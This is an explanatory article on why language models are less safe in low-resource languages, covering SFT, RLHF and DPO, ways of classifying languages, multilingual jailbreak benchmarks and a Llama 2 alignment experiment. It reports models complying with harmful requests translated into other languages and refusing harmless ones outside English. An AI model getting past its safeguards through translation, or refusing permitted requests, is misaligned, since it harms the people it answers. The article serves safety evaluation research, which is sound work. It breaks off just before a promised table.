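# Gaps between high- and low-resource languages under supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

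## What do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do, and what makes a language low-resource?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers build one in two broad steps. The first, pretraining, produces a base model, which has a wide command of language but does not consistently answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. The second, alignment training, aims to make the model helpful and safe. Its best-known methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the scores they get. Researchers developed both methods mainly in English, and both tend to work less well in languages with little digital text.

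Suppose someone asks a model, "How can I get into my neighbour's house without him knowing?" Someone else asks the same question in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria, Niger and nearby countries: *Ta yaya zan shiga gidan maƙwabcina ba tare da ya sani ba?* A well-aligned model should decline to give instructions in both languages, because the question may well come from a burglar.

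### The training stages

In pretraining, the model processes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Given the burglary question, a base model may continue with a second question, as a web forum page might, or it may list ways in, refuse, or continue in many other ways.

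At this point, the model's knowledge of Hausa comes from the Hausa in its pretraining text and from whatever carries over from other languages. Pretraining text is divided very unevenly among languages. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that just over 5% of them were high-quality non-English text, spread across more than 30 languages. *AfroBench* (2023), a test of language models on African languages, describes several open models as having only limited coverage of those languages.

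SFT uses the same next-token exercise on much more selective material. Each training example pairs a request, x, with a good answer, y. For the burglary question, y might be a polite refusal. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes smaller, is

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer and π is the probability that the model gives it. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. Only the tokens of the answer count, not those of the request. The model sees what a good reply looks like, but never a good reply beside a bad one.

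RLHF adds that comparison, and it does so through a second model. People, or another language model, rank two answers to the same request. In the Hausa case these might be a refusal (y⁺, the preferred one) and a list of ways to get past a lock (y⁻). A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, by minimising

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the refusal scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Researchers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure. Random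 guessing would achieve 50%.

The reinforcement learning itself starts from the SFT model. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In full, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The logarithm, averaged over the model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets its weight. Suppose the model writes a Hausa refusal that scores 1.2 and is now 20 times as probable as it was under the SFT model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3 and the net value about 0.9. Dang and colleagues note that the model's text loses coherence without a penalty. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization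 (PPO). Under any algorithm, the score is the only thing in this step that separates a safe Hausa answer from a dangerous one, so a reward model that cannot judge Hausa gives RLHF very little useful signal.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on the ranked pairs themselves, with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

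This loss has the same form as the reward model's, but it replaces each score with β times the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, π_ref, which is the model as it was at the start of training. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability relative to the list of ways in. DPO is an offline method, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of answers and the model generates no new ones during training. This takes less compute, but if the model becomes likely to give a new kind of bad Hausa answer during training, no pair in the set will correct it.

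REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is an online method, like PPO, so it scores answers that the model writes during training. For each request, the model writes k answers, and training compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. Dang and colleagues used k = 2. If two Hausa answers score 1.5 and 0.5, the first gets a weight of +1 and training makes it more likely, while the second gets −1 and becomes less likely. PPO needs an additional network to estimate the expected score for a request. RLOO uses the average score of the other answers instead, which saves a good deal of computation.

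### Making the methods multilingual

These formulas are the same for every language, but the training data differs, and high-quality ranked answers hardly exist outside a few languages. The common remedy is to machine-translate English material.

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) used a model from Meta's No Language Left Behind (NLLB) project to translate the requests and answers in HH-RLHF, a public English collection of ranked answers, and then pooled the data from all the languages. They call SFT on the pooled data xSFT. For xRLHF, they trained a single reward model on the pooled pairs, then ran PPO on translated requests, starting from the xSFT model.

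Translation errors carry over into the training data. If the burglary question is mistranslated into Hausa as a question about visiting a neighbour, the model learns to refuse an innocent request. Translation systems are weakest where text is scarce, so the errors are probably concentrated in the languages that most need the data. Even an accurate translation tends to keep odd phrasing from its source, which researchers call translationese. Dang and colleagues tried to make use of this flaw. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages and collected two answers to each. One was written by a model in English and then machine-translated, and the other was written directly in the target language by a more multilingual model. The translated answer ranked lower 91% of the time. Preference training on these pairs therefore steers the model away from translationese, but the answer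 ranked better was often just the one that hadn't been translated.

The tests have the same weakness, to varying degrees. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages to make MultiJail, now a common benchmark. Gureja and colleagues translated their test items by machine and had people filter out the bad ones. Shen and colleagues translated their requests by machine, then used the same system to translate the replies back into English for grading, so a garbled reply may come from the model, the translator or both.

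### How researchers sort languages

A small number of speakers does not make a language low-resource. Finnish has far fewer speakers than Hausa, yet Finnish is high-resource and Hausa is low-resource. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) also uses Finnish to make this point. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares Dutch, with 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with 18 million. Dutch had about 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. Two large catalogues of language data held 69 items for Dutch and two for Somali.

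Their classification, still the most familiar, uses those two kinds of evidence to sort languages into six classes, from the "Left-Behinds" (0) to the "Winners" (5). Wikipedia pages serve as a proxy for unlabelled text, which is used for pretraining, and the catalogues serve as a proxy for labelled datasets, which people have annotated for a particular task.

| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
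|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Because the NLLB project was building a translation system, *No Language Left Behind* (2022) defines low-resource languages by counting pairs of matching sentences. A language is low-resource if fewer than one million such pairs are publicly available between it and any other language in the project. By this definition, 150 of the project's languages are low-resource, including Hausa. The one-million threshold is a choice, and a survey, *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021), found no agreed minimum. Some early work treated a million pairs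 as low-resource, while later studies tended to use half a million, or 100,000 for "extremely" low-resource.

Deng and colleagues were interested in what models see during pretraining, so they used each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Above 1% is high, from 0.1% to 1% is medium, and anything less is low. *SMaLL-100* (2022), which presents a smaller translation model, has four levels, the lowest being "very low". The same language can land in quite different places:

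| Language | *No Language Left Behind* | Deng and colleagues | *SMaLL-100* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | High | High | High |
| Chinese | High | High | Medium |
| Korean | High | Medium | Medium |
| Arabic | High | Medium | Medium |
| Swahili | High | Low | Low |
| Javanese | Low | Low | Medium |

Other schemes combine several criteria. *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of instruction following, considers speaker numbers, digital infrastructure, available tools and how much data from related languages can help. Georgian is rated lower under this scheme because it has no large related language to supply data.

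*ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) shows how loose the term "low-resource" has become. Researchers have applied it or a similar label to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. The paper's index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel text. Almost three-quarters score below 10. The index puts the six older classes in the expected order, but the classes explain only 61% of the variation in scores, and scores within class 0 range from 0 to 60.

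These differences in classification affect results. On MultiJail, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 14.92% of requests in the three languages that Deng and colleagues class as low-resource. The rate for Bengali, which NLLB classes as high-resource, was 28.25%. Without Bengali, the average falls to about 8.3%, below the 11.32% for the medium-resource group. The labels can also make a study's coverage seem broader than it is. Dang and colleagues describe their five-language training mixture as containing both higher- and lower-resource languages, but NLLB classes all 23 languages in their experiments as high-resource, so their findings may not hold for low-resource languages such as Hausa.

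### How studies measure safety and helpfulness

Safety tests send a model harmful requests and sort the replies, usually with another language model as the judge. Shen and colleagues use three categories: harmful, harmless (the model recognises the problem and refuses) and irrelevant (nonsense, or a reply that misses the request). They derive two measures:

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

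following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all replies

If 100 harmful requests in Hausa bring 24 harmful replies, 56 refusals and 20 irrelevant replies, the following rate is 80% and the harmful rate is 30% (24 of the 80 relevant replies). A refusal counts as following because the model has understood the request, so on harmful requests the following rate shows comprehension more than everyday usefulness.

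Attack success rate, or jailbreak success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Benchmarks differ in how they count irrelevant replies. Deng and colleagues keep them in the total, which gives 24% in the imagined case. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, treat invalid replies as missing data, though these were only 0.7% of their sample. The choice matters a great deal in a language the model barely understands. If the model's Hausa improved so that all 20 irrelevant replies became relevant, and they split between harm and refusal as before, the harmful rate among relevant replies would stay at 30%. The attack success rate on the full count would rise from 24% to 30%, making the model look less safe only because it understood more Hausa.

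Zhang and colleagues object to any single rate because it combines different causes of failure. They separately estimate how robust a model is, how hard a request is to handle safely, how much difficulty the language adds in general, and how much more it adds for that particular request. A mistranslated item, for instance, can affect the last estimate instead of counting against the model.

The common measure of helpfulness is the win rate. A judge sees two models' answers to the same request and picks one or declares a tie. Because of ties, a model can improve on its starting point with a win rate under 50%, so Dang and colleagues report wins minus losses. One model they report on won 46.4% of comparisons against its starting point and lost 38.9%, a net gain of 7.5 points. A win rate also depends on the opponent. A model could do equally well against the same opponent in Hausa and English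 and still give much worse answers in Hausa.

The language gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the low-resource and high-resource averages on the same measure. If training cuts the harmful rate from 80% to 40% in high-resource languages and from 80% to 60% in low-resource ones, the gap grows from zero to 20 points. The transfer ratio is the proportional improvement in low-resource languages divided by that in high-resource languages. In this example, it is a quarter divided by a half, or 0.5.

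### What "stronger" alignment can mean

RLHF comes after SFT and builds on it, but it does not necessarily have a larger effect. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, xRLHF started from the xSFT model and ended with a higher harmful rate than xSFT alone. More training data does not always improve results either. When Dang and colleagues increased their 23-language training set from 50,000 examples to 230,000, DPO's average win rate rose from 47.0% to 50.2%, while RLOO's fell from 54.0% to 53.4%. Llama 2's official chat version improved far more than either of the models that Shen and colleagues trained from the same base, but Meta has not disclosed the safety data behind it, so its advantage could come from the data as easily as from RLHF.

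## How large is the safety gap in current models?

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports that in 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. In results published in 2026, many models are still less safe in some languages than in English, but the size of the gap varies enormously between models, and some models are least safe in English. A language's resources predict the gap only loosely.

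### A statistical model of unsafe answers

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who collected 1.9 million replies. They sent the MultiJail requests, in all ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most models ran at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language. GPT-5.2 scored the replies, and the researchers reduced its scores to "safe" or "unsafe". Many of the models are smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

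The analysis uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the models take the place of the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer. The probability that model j answers request i safely in language L is

P(safe) = σ( α_i · [ θ_j + δ_jL − β_i − γ_L − τ_iL ] )

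where σ is again the sigmoid function and

- θ_j is the model's overall robustness, whatever the language;
- δ_jL is the model's particular strength or weakness in language L;
- β_i is how hard the request is to handle safely in English;
- γ_L is the difficulty that the language adds to every request;
- τ_iL is the further difficulty of this request in this language, which Zhang and colleagues call the cross-lingual safety gap;
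- α_i is how sharply the request separates robust models from weak ones.

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

For the burglary question, with α at 1 and δ at 0, a hypothetical model whose robustness exceeds the question's hardness by 2 would answer safely 88% of the time in English. If Hausa adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every request, the figure drops to 82%. If something about the Hausa version of this question adds another 1.5, it drops further to 50%. An ordinary success rate would show the fall from 88% to 50%, but not that most of it is specific to this question.

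Separating γ from τ takes an extra assumption. If every request were harder in Hausa by the same amount, the data could not show whether the language (γ) or the individual requests (τ) were responsible. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" requests, whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages, and held τ close to zero for them. Choosing these anchors is the weakest part of the method. The standard procedures for finding anchors failed on this data, so the researchers devised their own and tested it on simulated data. When half of the simulated requests had a gap, with sizes like those in the real data, 27% of the chosen anchors had one too.

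The estimates of τ also depend on the reference language. When the researchers refitted the model with other languages in place of English, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared only about 55 entries on average. That overlap is far greater than chance would produce, but it means the individual values of τ are only a rough guide. The ranking of models by robustness changed much less.

The model predicted well when Zhang and colleagues hid one language at a time and tested whether it could distinguish safe outcomes from unsafe ones in that language. Given one of each, it ranked the safe outcome higher 87.5% of the time, while predictions based on each language's average rate were no better than guessing. For a developer whose models were excluded from the data, a simple table of past rates for each request and language did slightly better than the full model (86.3% against 83.4%).

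### When English is the least safe language

English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations, less safe than even Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The share is similar when only one configuration per model is counted (6 of 16). xAI's Grok models show the pattern clearly, and the table gives their rates of unsafe replies before and after Zhang and colleagues removed blocked requests and replies that showed the model had not understood the language.

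| Language | Unsafe replies | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

Most of the difference comes from the Grok versions that answer without first reasoning through the request in writing. Their rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the versions that do reason first. But the study includes only four Grok models, so at least two of the six models that did worst in English come from other developers.

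Nobody has yet explained the reversal. It may be a product of the test, because people wrote the MultiJail requests in English, and wording that gets past a model's safeguards in English may become less effective when translated. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found the same reversal on XSafety, a benchmark made with Google Translate. But XSafety also consists of translated English requests, so that result can't rule out the explanation.

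Low-resource languages still do worse on other measures. Of the non-anchor requests, 44% were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. Models were also more likely in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili to answer the same request safely on one attempt and unsafely on another. Even so, most requests were no harder in Javanese than in English, a much smaller gap than in 2023.

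### Gaps in other recent tests

Other studies from 2026 find clearer safety losses outside English, but the size of the loss seldom matches how well-resourced the language is. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports on two small open models, tested with both unsafe and harmless requests in English and 11 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, although Turkish is better resourced than Bengali. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe requests about equally often in every language. Its gap appeared only on the harmless requests, of which it refused 6.4% in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

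The same Llama model did better in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). It gave unsafe replies to none of the 75 English requests and to 35 of the 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3%). The paper contrasts this with the 79% for GPT-4, but the two figures don't show a trend because the models and requests differ. With only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%.

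*Lumen-bench* (2026) tests models that can operate other software. It compares how each of 30 models behaves in other languages with how it behaves in English, so that one very unsafe model cannot create a gap in the average. When instructed to behave ethically, 14 models broke the rules more often in Hindi than in English, 4 less often, and 12 equally often. Portuguese, a high-resource language, gave almost the same result, with 14 models worse than in English and 5 better. The gap did not appear in every language or under every set of instructions. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that the open models Olmo, Gemma and two versions of Apertus gave unsafe answers 2.4 to 4.4 times as often to translated requests as to the English originals.

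*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) has the widest coverage, with ten models tested in English and 78 low-resource languages. Depending on the model, 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests answered safely in English got an unsafe answer in translation. Migone warns against using such figures to rank models, because nine of the ten changed rank when he computed the rate in three different ways from the same replies.

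A rate of this kind also doesn't measure the gap between languages. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to a different 20 in Hausa. It is equally safe in both languages, but its rate is 25%, because it answered 20 of the 80 requests that were safe in English unsafely in Hausa. The rate leaves out requests that get unsafe answers only in English, so it cannot detect the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found.

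### Requests written for each country

All these tests rely largely on translated requests. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses new requests written for ten countries, each paired with one language. A language model with web search proposed local forms of harm, and two native speakers from each country made the final selection. One Korean category is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system of lump-sum housing deposits. Each country has 450 disguised harmful requests and 100 everyday tasks that contain a cultural mistake.

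The attack success rates are high because Choi and colleagues kept only requests that had already worked against another model and counted partial or indirect help as a success. The table shows the average rate for ten leading models and the individual rates for three of them.

| Country (language) | Average of ten | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (Arabic) | 57.0% | 63.8% | 21.1% | 26.2% |
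| South Korea (Korean) | 52.8% | 45.3% | 7.1% | 38.9% |
| Spain (Spanish) | 48.3% | 50.2% | 4.2% | 48.2% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 47.9% | 58.0% | 6.0% | 21.1% |
| Germany (German) | 43.9% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 37.8% |
| France (French) | 43.6% | 52.9% | 3.3% | 34.4% |
| India (Hindi) | 42.2% | 48.7% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| Turkey (Turkish) | 39.1% | 33.8% | 3.8% | 31.3% |
| Indonesia (Indonesian) | 38.7% | 42.0% | 2.9% | 29.1% |
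| United States (English) | 34.5% | 40.4% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

On average, the models were safest with the American requests, but the rest of the ranking had little to do with how well-resourced each language is. For example, they were safer in Indonesian than in German, Spanish or Japanese. Safety varied far more between models than between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.8% of all requests, and Mistral Large 3 to 98.8%. Grok 4.20 was far safer in English than in any other language tested, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found for earlier Grok models on different requests.

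XL-SafetyBench can't show how much of the gap is due to language, because the requests differ from country to country and the Arabic ones may be harder. Choi and colleagues also describe their ten languages as high- to mid-resource, so the comparison excludes low-resource languages like Hausa.

### Incomprehension that looks like safety

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries. Models with lower attack success rates tended to give a larger share of irrelevant or incoherent replies to the same harmful requests (a correlation of −0.81). Several models that seemed to resist attacks were failing to give a sensible reply.

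The correlation exists partly because a reply can't be both harmful and irrelevant, so more of one leaves less room for the other. The results for individual models are stronger evidence. Seven models had attack success rates below 35%, and four of those gave more irrelevant replies than proper refusals. CroissantLLM, a French and English model, had an attack success rate of only 8.0%, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, but it scored near chance on a general knowledge test.

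The leading models hardly ever gave irrelevant replies on XL-SafetyBench. Incomprehension also mattered little in Zhang and colleagues' audit of Grok, where correcting for it changed the rates by less than one percentage point, even in Javanese, where about 4% of replies showed that the model hadn't understood. Incomprehension therefore can't explain why Grok did worst in English. It was a bigger concern in 2023, when Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave relevant replies in only about 80% of low-resource cases, and it may still be one in languages with less text than Javanese. Migone found that broken translations confounded the ranking of language families by risk, though the differences between models remained in every check.

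*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, separately reports a comprehension rate, the share of requests that the model understood. A model that appears safer in Yoruba than in English counts as safer only if its comprehension rate is also high.

### Bad translations

Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 of MultiJail's human translations, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The checkers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of the total. Because humans produced these translations, they should be more reliable than machine-made ones.

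Translation errors have little effect on the typical request, since translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ. They matter much more for extreme gaps. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most extreme and found six severe mistranslations. One turned a request about stealing a car into a Bengali question about warming one up. Only 43% of the replies counted as safe, although the Bengali question was nearly harmless.

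Translations of that one English request account for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study, and they distort one of its findings. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes. Theft ranks highest, with an average τ of 4.02 among the 100 largest gaps. Without the seven translations of the car request, the theft average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination, which the paper gives as an example of a category with smaller gaps. Weapons still rank fairly high, at 2.70.

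Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that translation leaves some types of harm almost intact but distorts or removes others. Tests translated from the same list can therefore cover different mixes of harms in different languages.

### Unreliable judges

Automatic judges are also less dependable in low-resource languages. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two people agreed with GPT-5.2's verdicts 93.2% and 96.6% of the time, but on only 30 replies per language. Two other models also judged a larger sample, and agreement among the three judges ranged from 0.80 in Korean to 0.66 in Javanese, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Changing the judge can shift a model's rate of unsafe replies by as much as some of the gaps between languages. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge instead of GPT-5.2.

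Results for West African languages are weaker still. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports only 72.4% agreement on whether Igbo replies were harmful when they were judged through translation. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, reports that in a first trial, up to 70% of automatic judgments on unsafe requests in those languages failed or were blocked because the material triggered the judges' own safeguards.

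A crude judge can produce a gap by itself. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The judge was a program that looked for English phrases such as "I can't" and otherwise counted only very short replies as refusals, so it would count a full, polite refusal in Hausa as compliance. The requests also differed in style, with the English ones blunt and many of the others placed in a story or a historical setting. For these reasons, and because there were only 14 requests per language, the 50-point difference between English and Hausa is weak evidence of how much less safe Gemini is in Hausa.

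The choice of requests and languages can exaggerate a gap even when the judging is sound. Welo Data, the company behind the 79-language study, runs a public leaderboard on which every model is less safe outside English. The company chose the leaderboard's 50 requests to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages, and it favoured languages with large gaps. The leaderboard is useful for finding weak spots, but it does not estimate what an ordinary speaker of those languages would encounter.

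### Harms that English tests miss

Even a perfect translation of an English safety test would cover only the harms that its English-speaking authors thought of. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu) reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that many fail to capture culturally specific harm. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that even large languages other than English get very little attention.

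The cultural half of XL-SafetyBench tests whether models identify plans that would cause offence, such as throwing away bread in Turkey. The ten leading models identified 83.2% of these problems when the user asked about them directly, but only 49.9% when the user mentioned them in passing while asking for help with an ordinary task. The average for these embedded problems was 69.5% in the United States and 37.7% in India. Models that resisted attacks did not always identify cultural problems. Grok 4.20 had a fairly low attack success rate of 30.6%, but identified only 25.4% of the embedded problems.

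Safety tests that use translated requests can overstate the danger for some models and understate it for others. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares translated requests with versions adapted to each culture. Five of seven leading open models gave fewer unsafe answers to the adapted versions on one benchmark, and six of seven did on another. Apertus-8B and one version of Olmo gave more unsafe answers to them.

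The safety gap has not been measured for most languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

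## What happened when one model was aligned by both methods in ten languages?

Tests of finished models can show that a gap exists, but to find which stage of training produced it, researchers have to train one base model in several ways and repeat the same test each time. Shen and colleagues did this with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The model was almost equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages before alignment training, but clearly safer in the high-resource ones afterwards. Their study raised the question of whether alignment training itself causes the gap, and later papers still rely heavily on its numbers.

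### The GPT-4 test

Shen and colleagues first tested GPT-4, sending it the same harmful requests in 19 languages in experiments they finished in August 2023. Its harmful rate was about 1% in high-resource languages and averaged 30% in low-resource ones, including 28% in Kamba (a language of Kenya), 32% in Hausa, 34% in Javanese and 38% in Igbo. GPT-4 also stayed on the subject less often in low-resource languages, where its following rate averaged 74%. Shen and colleagues named these two problems the "harmfulness curse" and the "relevance curse".

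OpenAI has never released GPT-4's base model, so outsiders could not tell whether the problems came from pretraining or from alignment training. Meta had released both a base model and a chat model for Llama 2, so researchers could compare the two and train new versions from the same base model.

### How the experiment worked

Shen and colleagues used the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which was small even at the time. They chose five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Mongolian, Kamba, Igbo, Hausa and Urdu).

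They balanced the translated HH-RLHF data across the languages so that no language had more alignment data than another. SFT on this data produced xSFT, and training xSFT with PPO for 1,000 steps produced xRLHF. The whole experiment ran on four GPUs.

To save memory, Shen and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. They found that using LoRA had not weakened the safety training. The harmful rate in the low-resource languages was 70.6% with LoRA and 70.0% with ordinary SFT, which changes every parameter. Ordinary SFT also lowered the base model's score for single questions on MT-Bench, a general test scored from 1 to 10, from 4.78 to 4.34, while LoRA raised it to 5.00.

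For the safety test, GPT-4 judged the replies after the NLLB model had translated them back into English.

### Harmful rates before and after training

The table shows the harmful rate for each language, with Meta's own chat model in the last column.

| Language | Base model | xSFT | xRLHF | Meta's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 52% | 63% | 30% |
| Chinese | 76% | 59% | 69% | 43% |
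| Spanish | 79% | 54% | 64% | 36% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 60% | 65% | 35% |
| French | 70% | 62% | 69% | 34% |
| **High-resource average** | **77.4%** | **57.4%** | **66.0%** | **35.6%** |
| Mongolian | 83% | 73% | 75% | 64% |
| Kamba | 74% | 73% | 78% | 44% |
| Igbo | 82% | 70% | 79% | 69% |
| Hausa | 89% | 69% | 78% | 49% |
| Urdu | 74% | 68% | 80% | 59% |
| **Low-resource average** | **80.4%** | **70.6%** | **78.0%** | **57.0%** |
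| **Language gap (points)** | **3.0** | **13.2** | **12.0** | **21.4** |

The base model has a small gap of 3.0 points, and its harmful rate is higher in English than in every other language except Hausa. All three trained models have a much wider gap, although their average harmful rate is lower than the base model's in both groups of languages.

Individual languages varied widely around these averages. SFT on the pooled data (xSFT) cut the harmful rate by 34 points in English but by only 8 in French. In Hausa it fell by 20 points, more than in Chinese, Portuguese or French, while in Kamba it fell by only 1. The paper's abstract says that training in lower-resource languages "yields minimal improvement", which is true of Kamba but hard to reconcile with the result for Hausa. Even so, every high-resource language had a lower harmful rate after xSFT than every low-resource language.

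Meta's chat model has less consistent results. Its harmful rate in Kamba, 44%, is almost the same as in Chinese, and 25 points lower than in Igbo. Kamba has far less digital text than Chinese, so the amount of text in a language cannot be the only thing that determines these rates.

### Why xRLHF cannot stand for RLHF in general

Shen and colleagues gave xRLHF the same training as xSFT plus a further stage, which raised the harmful rate in all ten languages. The average rose by 8.6 points in the high-resource group and by 7.4 in the low-resource group. In Kamba and Urdu, xRLHF was more harmful than the base model.

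The gap narrowed slightly, from 13.2 points to 12.0, but only because performance fell more in the high-resource languages than in the low-resource ones. This is not an improvement in fairness. RLHF was the weaker method in this experiment, so the result also does not support the idea that RLHF widens the gap because it is stronger than SFT.

Shen and colleagues blame the reward model, which was no better than guessing in the low-resource languages. That may explain the result in Urdu or Igbo, but it is less convincing for the high-resource languages, where the reward model did better than chance and the harmful rate still rose, from 52% to 63% in English. Since RLHF made the model more harmful even in English, something went wrong, whether in the reward model, the PPO settings or the data. We can therefore learn little from this run about how successful RLHF would affect the gap.

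### Training on English or Kamba alone

Shen and colleagues also trained models on data in a single language. They published full results for the SFT and RLHF versions of the English and Kamba models.

| Training | Harmful rate in English | In Kamba | High-resource average | Low-resource average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86% | 74% | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| English SFT | 43% | 76% | 65.6% | 79.6% |
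| English RLHF | 60% | 83% | 68.2% | 79.2% |
| Kamba SFT | 79% | 75% | 74.8% | 81.0% |
| Kamba RLHF | 82% | 78% | 74.6% | 80.8% |

English-only SFT halved the harmful rate in English, where it did better than SFT on all ten languages. The rate also fell by 6 to 8 points in Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese, but it rose by 6 points in French, and the low-resource average barely changed. The English-only RLHF model was again more harmful in English than the English-only SFT model, by 17 points, so mixing languages can't be why RLHF did badly.

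After training on Kamba, the model's harmful rate in Kamba rose by 1 point with SFT and by 4 with RLHF. Yet Kamba SFT lowered the rate in English by 7 points. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment data cannot make up for scarce pretraining data in a language.

Poor training data could also explain the Kamba result. All of the Kamba data came from a machine translation system, and if the translations were bad enough, even a model with excellent Kamba would have learned little from them. Separating the two explanations would have required some Kamba examples written or corrected by native speakers.

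Changes of a few points are also hard to interpret because the tables include no margins of error. After English safety training, the model's harmfulness in French rose by 6 points for no obvious reason. If that rise is noise, the 7-point fall in English after training on Kamba may be noise too.

### Most low-resource replies were irrelevant

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant replies, which make up most of the data in this experiment. The next table gives each model's following rate and its attack success rate with irrelevant replies included in the total. This attack success rate is the harmful rate multiplied by the following rate for each language, then averaged across languages.

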